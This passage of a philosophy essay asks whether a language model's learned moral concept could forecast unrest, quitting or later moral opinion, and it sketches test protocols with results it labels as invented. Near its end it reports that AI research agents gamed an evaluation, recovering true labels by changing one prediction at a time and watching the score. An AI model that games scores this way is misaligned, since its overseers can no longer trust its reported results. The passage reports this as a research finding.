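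A society's potential for unrest can differ widely from its actual unrest. Suppose one society has a potential of 0.6 and a 10 per cent chance that conditions will release it, while another has a potential of 0.3 and a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying the figures gives 0.06 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so we should expect more unrest in the society that treats people better. A forecaster therefore has to measure the opportunity to protest separately and in advance. Otherwise, she can explain the absence of unrest under any tyranny by saying that conditions haven't yet released the discontent. Railton accepts that the theory needs an informative account of these conditions and says nobody can know beforehand whether one is possible. He finds elements of one in histories of revolt by writers such as Charles Tilly and E. P. Thompson.

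The mechanism also depends on the victims' ability to cause trouble. Railton notes that children and future generations can't organise, and gain protection only when others take up their interests. Animals are in the same position. A concept that predicted unrest perfectly might therefore be a good guide to the treatment of dockworkers but no guide to the treatment of pigs.

### Slavery as a test case

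Philosophers call an account like Sturgeon's a moral explanation. *Moral Explanations* gives another example in its abstract, that slavery's injustice contributed to its demise. Joshua Cohen gave the fullest defence of this claim in *The arc of the moral universe* (1997).

Cohen argues that slaves had basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Slavery was unjust because it denied them these interests on terms that nobody would freely have accepted. Its conflict with those interests also made it less viable than rival systems. Slaves resisted work, ran away and sometimes revolted, and owners had to pay for constant coercion. In war, a slave society couldn't count on much of its own population. In the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union side, and about 180,000 Black men, many of them former slaves, served in its army. The injustice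 also moved abolitionists to act, though Harman could reply that their belief that slavery was unjust is enough to explain what they did.

The desertions fit Railton's mechanism well, since people who had never read an abolitionist pamphlet still ran towards the Union lines. But slavery's injustice can't explain when it ended. Slavery in Brazil was unjust in 1700 and ended in 1888, so something that changed must explain why it ended then. Railton points out that plantation slavery, one of the most brutal arrangements ever, arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He expects a slow, uneven trend towards including groups that can mobilise, but only in some circumstances, and he thinks the trend can run the other way in others.

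*The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, a review of Cohen's collected essays, expresses doubt that an institution's injustice helps much in predicting whether it will survive. People are good at persuading themselves that justice, properly understood, supports the institution they benefit from. Christopher Brown, a historian of the abolition movement, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the end of slavery doesn't suggest that moral progress is inevitable. A single case that everyone already knows about can't settle how much knowing that an institution is unjust improves a forecast. That would take a record of which institutions lasted, covering many just and unjust ones.

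### Does the moral term do any work?

Cohen's opponents can accept everything he says about desertion and revolt but object that hunger, beatings and the wish to escape explain these events without any mention of injustice. Leiter judges explanations by simplicity and by consilience, which means accounting for many different kinds of fact. He argues that an explanation in terms of people's interests and psychology covers the same events and also explains why people hold moral beliefs. Adding moral facts makes it more complicated and explains nothing more. He sees no reason to expect moral facts in the best causal account of our experience.

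*Just No Damned Good* also argues from supervenience that whenever a moral property seems to explain an event, the non-moral facts that give rise to the property explain it equally well. If a regime is unjust because it jails people without trial, the jailings are enough to explain a riot against it.

Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, objects to Railton in more detail. Wrongness could be a tendency to draw disapproval from fully informed people who count everyone's interests equally. But such people hardly exist, so their disapproval can't be what causes riots. Wrongness could instead be whatever feature these ideal judges would disapprove of, which Railton thinks is the discounting of some people's interests. Sinclair asks what discounting means.

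If discounting people's interests means leaving them unmet, it isn't the same as wrongness, because even the fairest government has to leave some interests unmet. If it means ignoring those interests when making decisions, it needn't cause unrest. Sinclair imagines an affluent society whose lawmakers think only of high earners but whose laws happen to serve everyone well, and he expects its citizens to be content. If discounting means both, he thinks the unmet interests cause the unrest on their own, because a hungry person gets little comfort from knowing that officials considered her.

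Sinclair offers no data for this last claim, and some experiments count against it. In 1995 Sally Blount had people decide whether to accept a proposed division of money, knowing that a refusal would leave both sides with nothing. They were willing to accept less when a random device had set the division than when another person had set it and stood to gain, so they were responding to how the division was made and not only to its size. But they may have been reacting to their belief that the division was unfair, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of the unfairness itself. A test of Railton's mechanism has to measure both the belief and the unfairness.

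### A test for a learned concept

Moral philosophers seldom specify how unjust an institution is before they look at what happened to it. A model could do this if researchers trained it on people's verdicts about everyday acts, such as lies, thefts and broken promises, then froze it and had it score institutions whose later history was not in its training data.

Suppose researchers choose garment factories and try to predict the share of workers who will quit in the next year. The model reads each factory's rulebook with all names removed. News reports would be a bad source because reporters write more harshly about a factory after a strike. The researchers also record the non-moral ingredients: pay, injuries, hours, the gap between the highest and lowest wages, and local unemployment, which affects how easily a worker can leave. They ask the workers in an anonymous survey whether the factory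 treats them fairly.

Two further measurements provide comparisons. The first is a control concept, politeness, scored by a probe trained in the same way on etiquette questions. For the second, people from the same pool that labelled the training data read the rulebooks and rate how wrong each factory's practices are.

The researchers build each forecast as a weighted sum and set the weights using some of the factories in Turkey. They test the forecasts on other Turkish factories, and then on 200 factories in Mexico without changing the weights. The table gives invented results. The error is the mean squared deviation, as for the opinion forecasts.

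| Forecast from | Error in Turkey | Error in Mexico |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Turkish average for every factory | 64 | 81 |
| Non-moral ingredients | 36 | 64 |
| Ingredients and workers' opinions | 30 | 49 |
| Ingredients, workers' opinions and politeness score | 29 | 47 |
| Ingredients, workers' opinions and outside readers' ratings | 29 | 40 |
| Ingredients, workers' opinions and the model's moral score | 29 | 36 |

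In Turkey the moral score reduces the error from 30 to 29, but so does the politeness score, so there is no sign that anything specifically moral helps. In Mexico the moral score reduces the error from 49 to 36, which lowers the typical miss from 7 points to 6, while the politeness score reduces the error only to 47. Leiter's objection would then fail for this short list of ingredients, though he could ask for a longer one.

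Even this gain could be partly due to chance. Suppose the improvement in squared error varies from factory to factory with a standard deviation of 80. Across 200 factories, the average improvement of 13 has a standard error of 80 ÷ √200, or about 5.7, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 24. With 50 factories, the interval would run from about −9 to 35, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the score didn't improve predictions.

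The moral score beats the outside readers' ratings by only 4 in Mexico, well within the noise. Ordinary readers therefore also know most of what the score captures about factories. People are fairly good at telling which treatment others will resent, and the judgment hypothesis implies that a model trained on their verdicts would learn this too.

A model can also beat the people it learned from without any extra information. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, and most of the formulas matched the recorded diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. Clinicians get tired and inconsistent, but a formula applies their usual weights every time. A model's lead over a few outside readers could have the same cause, so researchers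 should compare the model with the average of many readers, whose random mistakes largely cancel out.

The choice of outcome also matters, because some outcomes are closer to moral judgments than others. Trust in managers is close to one, since a worker who says she doesn't trust her manager usually thinks he has behaved badly. Wellbeing surveys record feelings, which depend less on moral views. Quitting a job or deserting an army is behaviour, though a person may do it on principle. Stress-related illness is probably furthest from moral opinion, so predicting it would be the strongest evidence that a concept tracks something other than what people think.

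The test could also check Railton's claim about timing. Researchers would pick factories that the model gives low scores but whose workers rate them as fair. If Railton is right, absences should rise first and the workers' ratings should fall later. If the ratings fall first or never change, that would be evidence against his proposed mechanism. The ratings should be anonymous because frightened workers may call a factory fair after they have stopped believing it, which would make their opinions seem to change later than they did.

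Testing Sinclair's objection requires a different comparison. In one factory, managers cut everyone's hours after a flood, including the directors', so the workers' interests go unmet although nobody has discounted them. In another, managers make every rule for their own convenience, but the workers happen to do well. If workers leave the first factory in large numbers and stay at the second, Sinclair is right, and a good forecast needs only a measure of unmet interests.

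### Why an added gain is hard to find

If moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, a complete list of the non-moral facts about a factory fixes its moral status. A moral score that tracked this status perfectly would add no information to that list. If adding the score improves researchers' predictions, then either their list is incomplete or their formula combines its items poorly.

A small example shows how the formula can matter. Suppose discontent is 10 in factories that impose dangerous work on people who haven't agreed to it and 0 in all others. Danger and consent are each either present or absent, and the four combinations are equally common. The best forecast that simply adds a number for danger and a number for consent is:

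discontent = 2.5 + 5 × danger − 5 × consent

The formula predicts 7.5 for danger without consent, where the true value is 10, and it is also off by 2.5 in each of the other three cases. Adding a moral score that is 1 for danger without consent and 0 otherwise makes the forecast exact. A critic can get the same result by adding the non-moral term danger × consent instead. A flexible enough formula built from the non-moral facts can capture any pattern that the moral score captures.

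Flexible formulas need a lot of data, though. With six yes-or-no facts about each factory there are 64 combinations, so 400 factories would give about six examples of each. A forecast from the moral score alone requires estimating only a constant and a weight. In Turkey, where the researchers have plenty of data, the flexible formula may predict just as well as the moral score. It is likely to predict poorly in Mexico, where employers may mistreat people in ways that are rare in Turkey, such as locking the exits or docking pay for visits to the toilet. A moral concept that captured what such practices have in common would already cover them.

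Putnam defended this kind of explanation with the example of a wooden peg. A square peg one inch across won't go through a round hole one inch in diameter. Someone could work this out from the positions of the peg's atoms, but the explanation from shape is better because it also covers steel pegs. A moral term might improve an explanation in the same way, by covering many kinds of mistreatment that share no physical description.

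Sinclair points out that the kinds of wrongdoing may share nothing except that ideal judges would disapprove of them. In that case, knowing that an arrangement was wrong would tell us nothing about its effects, and a moral score fitted in one country would fail to predict effects in another. So the transfer to Mexico tests both his suspicion and Railton's optimism. Success would show that the model had found a common feature with predictable effects. The critic could still describe that feature without moral vocabulary, perhaps as "treatment that people resent". Railton can accept this, because he thinks moral rightness is a natural property, and natural properties often have more than one name. A non-naturalist would deny that the experiment had found the moral property.

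### Evidence from civil wars

Delphi's designers and the researchers who probed ETHICS and talkie compared models with people's opinions, but didn't ask whether a learned moral concept could forecast desertion or revolt. Political scientists have come closer to testing Railton's mechanism, but they haven't used a model's moral concept or any moral score.

In a 2010 study, Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min examined which ethnic groups had rebelled since 1946. Groups that the state excluded from power were more likely to start a conflict with the government, especially if they had recently lost power, and so were groups with a greater capacity to mobilise. This is much what Railton would expect, including the effect of losing something people were used to having. But exclusion from power is a political fact that researchers can code without deciding whether it is unjust, which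 is Leiter's point.

Earlier work by James Fearon and David Laitin shows why the comparison needs measures of opportunity. In 2003 they found that poverty, political instability, rough terrain and a large population helped identify the countries at risk of civil war, while measures of grievance, such as income inequality, added little. They used figures for whole countries, which can hide how a single group is treated, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. A moral score would have to improve on both sets of variables.

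Researchers could add moral ratings to data like these by having a model rate short descriptions of how each state treated each group, with the names removed. A current model would still recognise many of the cases, because its training data covers the wars that followed. Talkie's training data contains much less about anything after 1930. It could rate the laws that colonial subjects lived under in that year, covering land, forced labour, taxes and the vote, and researchers could check whether the worst-rated colonies had the most revolts over the next thirty years. Talkie was trained only on English text, and much of its material on the colonies was written by people who approved of the empire. If its moral concept still predicted which colonies later revolted, and did so better than figures for poverty, past unrest and garrison size, that success would be hard to explain as copying those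 writers' opinions of the empire.

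## Checking a moral prediction when there is no answer key

If talkie's moral concept did pick out the colonies that later revolted, historians could confirm the revolts but couldn't look up which colonies had been unjust. The same difficulty arises whenever a learned concept departs from what most people think. In the care-home example, the model's moral feature counts against the undisclosed sedatives, while most raters see nothing wrong with them. To find out whether the feature or the raters are mistaken, we seem to need to know already whether the practice is wrong, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the model's output.

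Scientists have been caught in circles like this one, and they still managed to learn something.

### Thermometers before anyone had a standard

In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, according to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on a book by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang. Instrument makers improved matters by choosing fixed points, events they believed always happened at the same temperature, such as water boiling. They marked two of these on the tube and divided the space between them into equal parts. Even the fixed points needed checking, because water in a clean, smooth vessel can pass its usual boiling point without boiling.

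Equal divisions also assume that the liquid expands evenly. According to the NYU notes, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, you would have to compare each liquid's height with the true temperature at many points, which would require a thermometer you already knew was right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

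A learned moral concept is in a similar position. Researchers can calibrate it on cases where everyone agrees, such as torturing someone for fun and rescuing a drowning child. Two concepts that match on those cases may still give different verdicts on the sedatives case.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. One object can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of a good type should agree even if their makers vary the details. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Regnault could therefore reject mercury for precise work, but he hadn't proved that air was right, since someone could always think of another detail to vary.

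Researchers can apply Regnault's consistency test to a moral concept by rewording each case, retraining the model from a different random start, or fitting the probe to a different half of the labels, and checking whether the verdicts stay the same. The probes that Xu and colleagues trained on ETHICS changed their outputs when only the wording changed, so they would fail. But a concept that classed every illegal act as wrong could pass all these tests.

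Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with something imperfect, use it to build something better, and then use that to correct what they started with. Physicists eventually had a firmer basis for temperature when Lord Kelvin defined it by the behaviour of an ideal heat engine, without reference to any particular liquid or gas. Moral philosophers, including Railton, have proposed definitions that might serve the same purpose, but they don't agree on one.

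### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that his aluminium cylinders had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, which meant either that the waves weren't there or that the new detectors weren't good enough.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and called their difficulty the experimenter's regress. In a passage quoted in the University of Pittsburgh notes, he says that the correct outcome depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. To find out, we must build a good detector and look, but we can't tell that a detector is good until it has given the correct outcome. Voleti (2021), in *Experimenter’s Regress*, compares this to the ancient problem of the criterion, in which we need a standard to recognise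 truths and need some truths to choose the standard.

Physicists did reach a verdict. Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 nobody believed Weber had seen the waves, although Weber never changed his mind. What ended the argument is still disputed. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, summarises Collins as holding that calibrating an instrument can't break the circle, and that agreement from outside the experiments has to do so. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin, who wrote *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), answers that calibration gives physicists a good reason to trust a result before they interpret it.

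Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by giving them small electrical kicks of known strength and checking that the kicks registered. Weber's method of analysing the data detected these kicks less reliably than theirs. He could reply that real waves might not resemble electrical kicks. He had also reported matching signals from his detector and another group's, but the critics discovered that the clocks on the two recordings were about four hours apart, which was harder for him to explain. No wave could have produced those matches, so his method was finding signals where there were none. The critics could establish this without knowing whether gravitational waves existed.

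The circularity can persist even after a success. In 2015, the LIGO observatories detected gravitational waves from merging black holes. The philosopher Elder describes how physicists interpret such signals using models of the mergers. Physicists must assume the models are valid to say what produced a signal, but they can establish their validity only from the same signals.

### Later judgments from people who have not seen the verdict

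The most obvious way to check a moral concept's predictions is to record the model's verdicts, then ask people who know nothing about those verdicts to judge the same cases, with the evidence and time that considered judgments need.

Whoever prepares the material can decide the result without meaning to. In the care-home case, many judges will condemn the sedatives if they read only the residents' accounts, but many won't if they read only the night staff's. People who don't know the model's verdict should therefore collect the evidence and give each side equal space.

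A day of reading may also make people harsher about everything, because almost any practice harms someone. A concept that classed most things as wrong would then seem to predict the change. To guard against this, the same kind of panel should judge comparison cases in which the model agreed with the public. The measure of success is how much more often opinion reverses in the cases where the model disagreed.

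A shared interest is harder to deal with, because on some questions there may be nobody without a personal stake. Most people who could sit on a panel about pig farming eat pork, and if researchers chose only vegetarians, they would be selecting for an opinion. Future generations cannot sit on any panel. If a model's prediction differed from public opinion on questions like these, a panel's refusal to change its mind would be weak evidence that the prediction was wrong.

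### A web of expected relations

Psychologists had a version of this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, which have no correct score to look up. Most of the field adopted, at least in principle, the answer Cronbach and Meehl gave in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They call an attribute such as anxiety a construct, and say that a test measures it if the scores relate to other things as the theory of the construct predicts.

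"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, then ambition is a poor explanation. None of these measurements is the true standard of anxiety, and each could be faulty, but together they narrow down what the test could be measuring.

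Cronbach and Meehl also use the example of the thermometer. People first noticed that some things feel hotter than others, and the height of a column of mercury roughly matched those feelings. But the thermometer gave more regular results than touch. Different observers got the same reading, and a substance melted at nearly the same reading each time. Scientists had first checked the thermometer against the sense of touch, but they eventually used the thermometer to correct it. This is the best precedent for a model that corrects the people it learned from.

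To apply the method to a moral concept, researchers first write down relations that nearly all moral theories accept. Other things being equal, an act is worse if it does more harm, if the person intended the harm and if the victim hadn't consented. The victim having a foreign name doesn't make it worse. Most people's verdicts also fit these relations, so a concept that merely tracks judgments will fit them too. The useful cases are those where people's verdicts don't fit. For example, raters might condemn a theft more harshly when the thief is a foreigner, while a probe fitted to their verdicts shows a much smaller difference. The probe then fits the relations better than its raters do, as the thermometer did. But averaging alone could produce this result, because if half the raters favour one nationality and half favour the other, their biases cancel out in the labels.

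Only people who accept the same web can accept the validation. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, two psychologists disagree about whether aggressiveness includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Moral philosophers are even further apart. Someone who cares only about total welfare will expect a good concept to classify breaking a promise as right when it does more good than harm, and a follower of Kant will take that classification as a sign that the concept is faulty.

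Failed predictions are also too easy to explain away. Cronbach and Meehl say a prediction can fail because the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong or the experiment was badly done. A researcher who is fond of her concept will be drawn to the second and third explanations. Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes the theory to fit a failure to gather new data before relying on the new version. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow this advice at all, and concludes that nobody knows whether many popular psychological measures are valid.

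### Control concepts

A control concept shows how often the test produces a success when there is no moral truth to find, much as the misaligned clocks did for Weber's detector. If an etiquette probe trained in the same way also predicts later moral opinion, the success isn't specific to the moral probe. This is a realistic worry because Liga and colleagues found overlap between moral and other verdicts.

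Political leaning should be among the controls. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for drawing out what a model knows with no human labels, or with labels only for much easier questions. One dataset contained public statements that fact-checkers had marked true or false, and each statement also had a political label that was unrelated to its truth. When the researchers asked for truth, nearly every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the truth labels. They suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature stands out most in the network. In moral data, political leaning and wrongness are related, so a probe could mistake one for the other more easily.

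The choice of control can distort the result in either direction. Etiquette and morality both forbid humiliating a guest, so an etiquette probe may pass the moral test and make the moral probe look worse than it is. A spelling probe would fail the whole test and make the moral probe look good. A control will also do badly simply because its raters often disagreed about the labels. Researchers should use several controls, some closer to morality than others, with labels about as consistent as the moral ones.

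### Agreement between separate sources

If concepts learned from unrelated material lead to the same unexpected verdict, a quirk of one source can't explain the agreement. Researchers could take one model trained only on historical English texts and another trained only on historical Chinese texts, fit a probe to each using verdicts from its own tradition, and look for practices that both probes classify as wrong even though both societies accepted them.

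The history of science has a mixed example of this. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and their figures agreed with each other but not with his. According to the NYU notes, Chang judged each rival standard to be as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and thought their main strength was their agreement. But the critics were right that Wedgwood's temperatures were far too high.

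Agreement between concepts is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose two concepts each give the right verdict on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a prejudice common to both societies makes both concepts wrong on a fifth of the questions, and that each is independently right on 87.5 per cent of the rest, so that each still scores 70 per cent overall. When they agree, they are right only 74 per cent of the time. Adding a third concept that shares the prejudice lowers the figure to 73 per cent, because all three still agree on every question the prejudice makes them get wrong but agree less often on the others.

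Human societies probably share some prejudices, such as a preference for humans over other animals. They have also traded, translated each other's books and sent out missionaries for centuries, so researchers can't assume that two moral traditions are independent.

### Rehearsal where the answers are known

Researchers can also calibrate the whole method, as physicists did with their electrical kicks, by trying it on questions where the supervisors make mistakes but the true answers are on file. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large rehearsal of this kind at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small model in place of the people. Their procedure had three steps:

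1. Train a small model on true answers, and have it label new examples. Its labels contain many errors.
2. Train a much larger model on those faulty labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on true answers, to find the best score it could have reached.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − supervisor's score)

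If the supervisor gets 70 per cent right, the student 80 and a copy of the student trained on true answers 90, the student has recovered 0.5 of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that exactly reproduced its supervisor's answers would score 0.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students recovered only about a tenth. Adding a training term that favoured the student's own confident answers raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent when supervisor and student were furthest apart in capability.

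The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer of them. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the errors. Burns and colleagues could get higher accuracy by stopping training at the peak, but they needed the true answers to find it, so this method can't be used on questions without an answer key.

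The 22 language tasks included some on ethics, where the "true answers" were human labels. A high score on those tasks shows that a student matched people's verdicts better than its small supervisor did, but not that it could judge better than people. Burns and colleagues also warn that their students were pretrained on human text containing correct answers, which may have made the students' knowledge too easy to elicit. They call this problem pretraining leakage.

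*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits of training a strong model on a weaker one's labels to the quality of the supervisor and to the training objective, and warns against training the student too long. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) removed the supervisor. Their method searches for logically consistent labels, each of which the model can predict from the others. It reached 80 per cent accuracy at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, while human annotators reached 60. But it did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because it can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. What people call wrong is surely prominent in a language model, but wrongness itself may not be, if the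 two differ.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on a mix of mathematics and statements of liberal and conservative values. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, but every method gave the political claims scores nearly as extreme as the mathematical ones. So high confidence is no sign that a question has an answer. They warn that such failures will go unnoticed in real use, because nobody will have the answers needed to detect them.

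*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine AI agents that worked on the original problem. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the best of the methods two of the researchers had spent a week tuning. But one of the agents' best ideas gave no clear gain in a trial at commercial scale. The agents also found shortcuts. In a test of mathematical solutions, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. They also worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had set aside a different kind of test data to catch shortcuts, but ideas that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well on the set-aside data too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

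Forecasts of later opinion also have to carry over from one period to another, and *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how that can fail. In a set of biological data, models learned well from indirect labels within one setting. When the researchers tested on data from another time, one model's predictions were worse than always guessing the average. They attribute this to supervision drift, a change in how the labels relate to the cases. Moral labels may drift too, if people in 1930 and 2030 apply the word "cruel" to different things.

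None of these rehearsals involves a mistake that nearly everyone shares, which is the feature that matters most for ethics. Medicine could supply such a mistake. Doctors before 1931 approved of many treatments that later research showed to be harmful. British parents, for instance, gave babies teething powders containing mercury until doctors linked them to a serious illness in the late 1940s. Researchers could take talkie, fit a probe for "harmful to the patient" to labels from medical books of the 1920s, and score it on treatments the books got wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly recommends testing AI research assistants on research that people completed after the model's training text ends.

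If the probe only repeated the doctors' errors, we would have little reason to trust the same method on moral questions. Success would be encouraging, but Weber's reply to his critics would also apply here. Treatments act on bodies whether or not anyone approves of them, and a method that recovers facts about bodies might recover nothing about wrongness.

### A full protocol

Each check can mislead in a different way, so a serious test should combine them and leave researchers as few choices as possible once the answers start to come in.

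1. Fix the concept. Choose the model, the labels and the method of reading the concept, rehearse the method on questions with known answers, and then publish the finished probe so that nobody can adjust it.
2. Set the cut-off. Record the date of the last text or label the concept could have learned from, and test it only on cases and judgments from after that date.
3. Register only predictions that depart from the baselines, which should include present opinion, the control concepts and the forecast of an ordinary language model. Drop any prediction that changes when someone rewords the case.
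4. Name the judges and the outcomes. Say who will decide, what they will read and how they will vote, and include at least one outcome that isn't a judgment.
5. Set the pass mark, along with the score that will count as a failure.
6. Count every miss, including those with a good excuse.

The third step makes the test hard, because every success is a case that all the baselines get wrong. It also leaves fewer cases to test, since most of the judgments a moral concept gets right are ones everybody already shares.

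### One run from start to finish

The following example is invented. In January 2027 a team in Lisbon takes an open model whose training text ends in December 2025 and that has had no preference training. After a medical rehearsal, they fit a probe to 4,000 descriptions of lies, thefts, broken promises and rescues, using labels from adults in Portugal, Kenya and Vietnam. After they publish the probe, three journalists who know nothing about it collect 300 practices that businesses and public bodies began in 2026 or later. Each practice gets a hundred-word description, and a survey measures Portuguese public opinion of it.

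The probe disagrees with the majority on 52 of the 300 practices. The team drops 11 of these because the probe's verdict changes when they reword the description. They drop another 17 because the same verdict comes from a politeness probe, a political-leaning probe or a current language model asked what well-informed people would conclude. That leaves 24 predictions to register. One concerns a removals firm that hires people recovering from addiction and withholds their wages until they have been sober for six months. Of the people surveyed, 74 per cent accept this, but the probe classes it as wrong.

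The team adds two comparison sets of 24 practices each, with public majorities of about the same size. In one set, only the politeness probe departs from the majority, and in the other, no probe does. The team draws a separate panel of 40 adults by lot for each of the 72 practices. Each panel spends a day hearing from the people who run the practice and the people it affects, then votes in secret. The organisers don't know which set a practice belongs to. The team counts a reversal if at least 24 of the 40 vote against the survey majority.

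In an earlier trial with other practices, panels reversed the majority 10 times out of 50. At that rate, 24 predictions would produce about five reversals by chance, and 11 or more about once in 260 attempts. To pass, the team requires at least 11 reversals and at least six more than in the politeness set. They will count seven or fewer as a failure and any other result as inconclusive.

| Set of 24 practices | Panels that reversed the majority |
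| --- | --- |
| Moral probe departs from public opinion | 13 |
| Only the politeness probe departs | 6 |
| No probe departs | 4 |

The moral probe passes on both conditions. The removals firm is among the 13, because former employees described being unable to leave a job they hated. In two of the 11 misses, the panel split too evenly to count either way, and the rules require the team to score these as misses. Four others involve something done in secret, such as a choir director who records each singer without warning and plays the mistakes back in private. The panel heard that the singers had agreed to this when they joined, and saw nothing wrong with it. The probe may partly be detecting secrecy, as the artefact hypothesis would predict. The team can't remove those four misses from the score, but they can record the suspicion and test it on new practices.

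Whether people leave is the one outcome that is not itself a moral judgment. For 10 of the practices that the probe classes as wrong and the public accepts, the team preregistered the prediction that staff or customers would leave at a higher rate over the next year than at similar organisations. This happened in seven of the 10. Coin tosses would get at least seven right 17 per cent of the time, so the result is inconclusive.

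### Whether every check ends in human judgment

A sceptic can accept the whole result and still deny that it has anything to do with moral truth. The panels were people making moral judgments, and people's moral views also supplied the web of expected relations and guided the choice of controls. The separate sources were also collections of human judgment, and the rehearsal had true answers only because it was about medicine. On this view, the team in Lisbon has found only a concept that predicts what people think after a day of listening.

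Bayes' rule shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a concept that tracked people's first reactions would get 20 per cent of the registered reversals right, and one that tracked wrongness would get 60 per cent. If the panels are independent, 13 hits and 11 misses favour the concept that tracked wrongness by nearly 800 to 1. But, as in the care-home example, a concept that tracked informed judgment would presumably do equally well, so the result can't distinguish between the two. The team made this rival explanation less likely by dropping every case where a language model could predict what informed people would conclude, but they didn't rule it out, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use in its answers.

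The realist replies that all evidence passes through observers. Galle, for example, had to look through a telescope to find Neptune. If evidence that comes through human responses could only be about those responses, astronomers could learn only about themselves. Scientists detect observers' errors by varying the conditions, comparing results from independent methods and checking observers against cases they understand, and the protocol uses the same checks.

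This reply shows that passing through human judgment doesn't by itself disqualify evidence, but it doesn't remove the difference Harman pointed to. Astronomers can explain how light from Neptune reached Galle's eye, and they have since checked his observation by largely independent means, including a spacecraft flyby in 1989. Nobody has a comparable account of how wrongness affects a juror in Lisbon that all sides accept. Naturalists such as Railton offer one, in which people's unmet interests produce the resentment that the panels heard about. They can also point to the leaving rates, which don't depend on anyone's verdict on the practice, although a sceptic can say that those rates measure only resentment. A non-naturalist has no such outcome to cite, and would have to argue that careful, disinterested people who agree are probably responding to a reason, as mathematicians who agree on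 a proof are.
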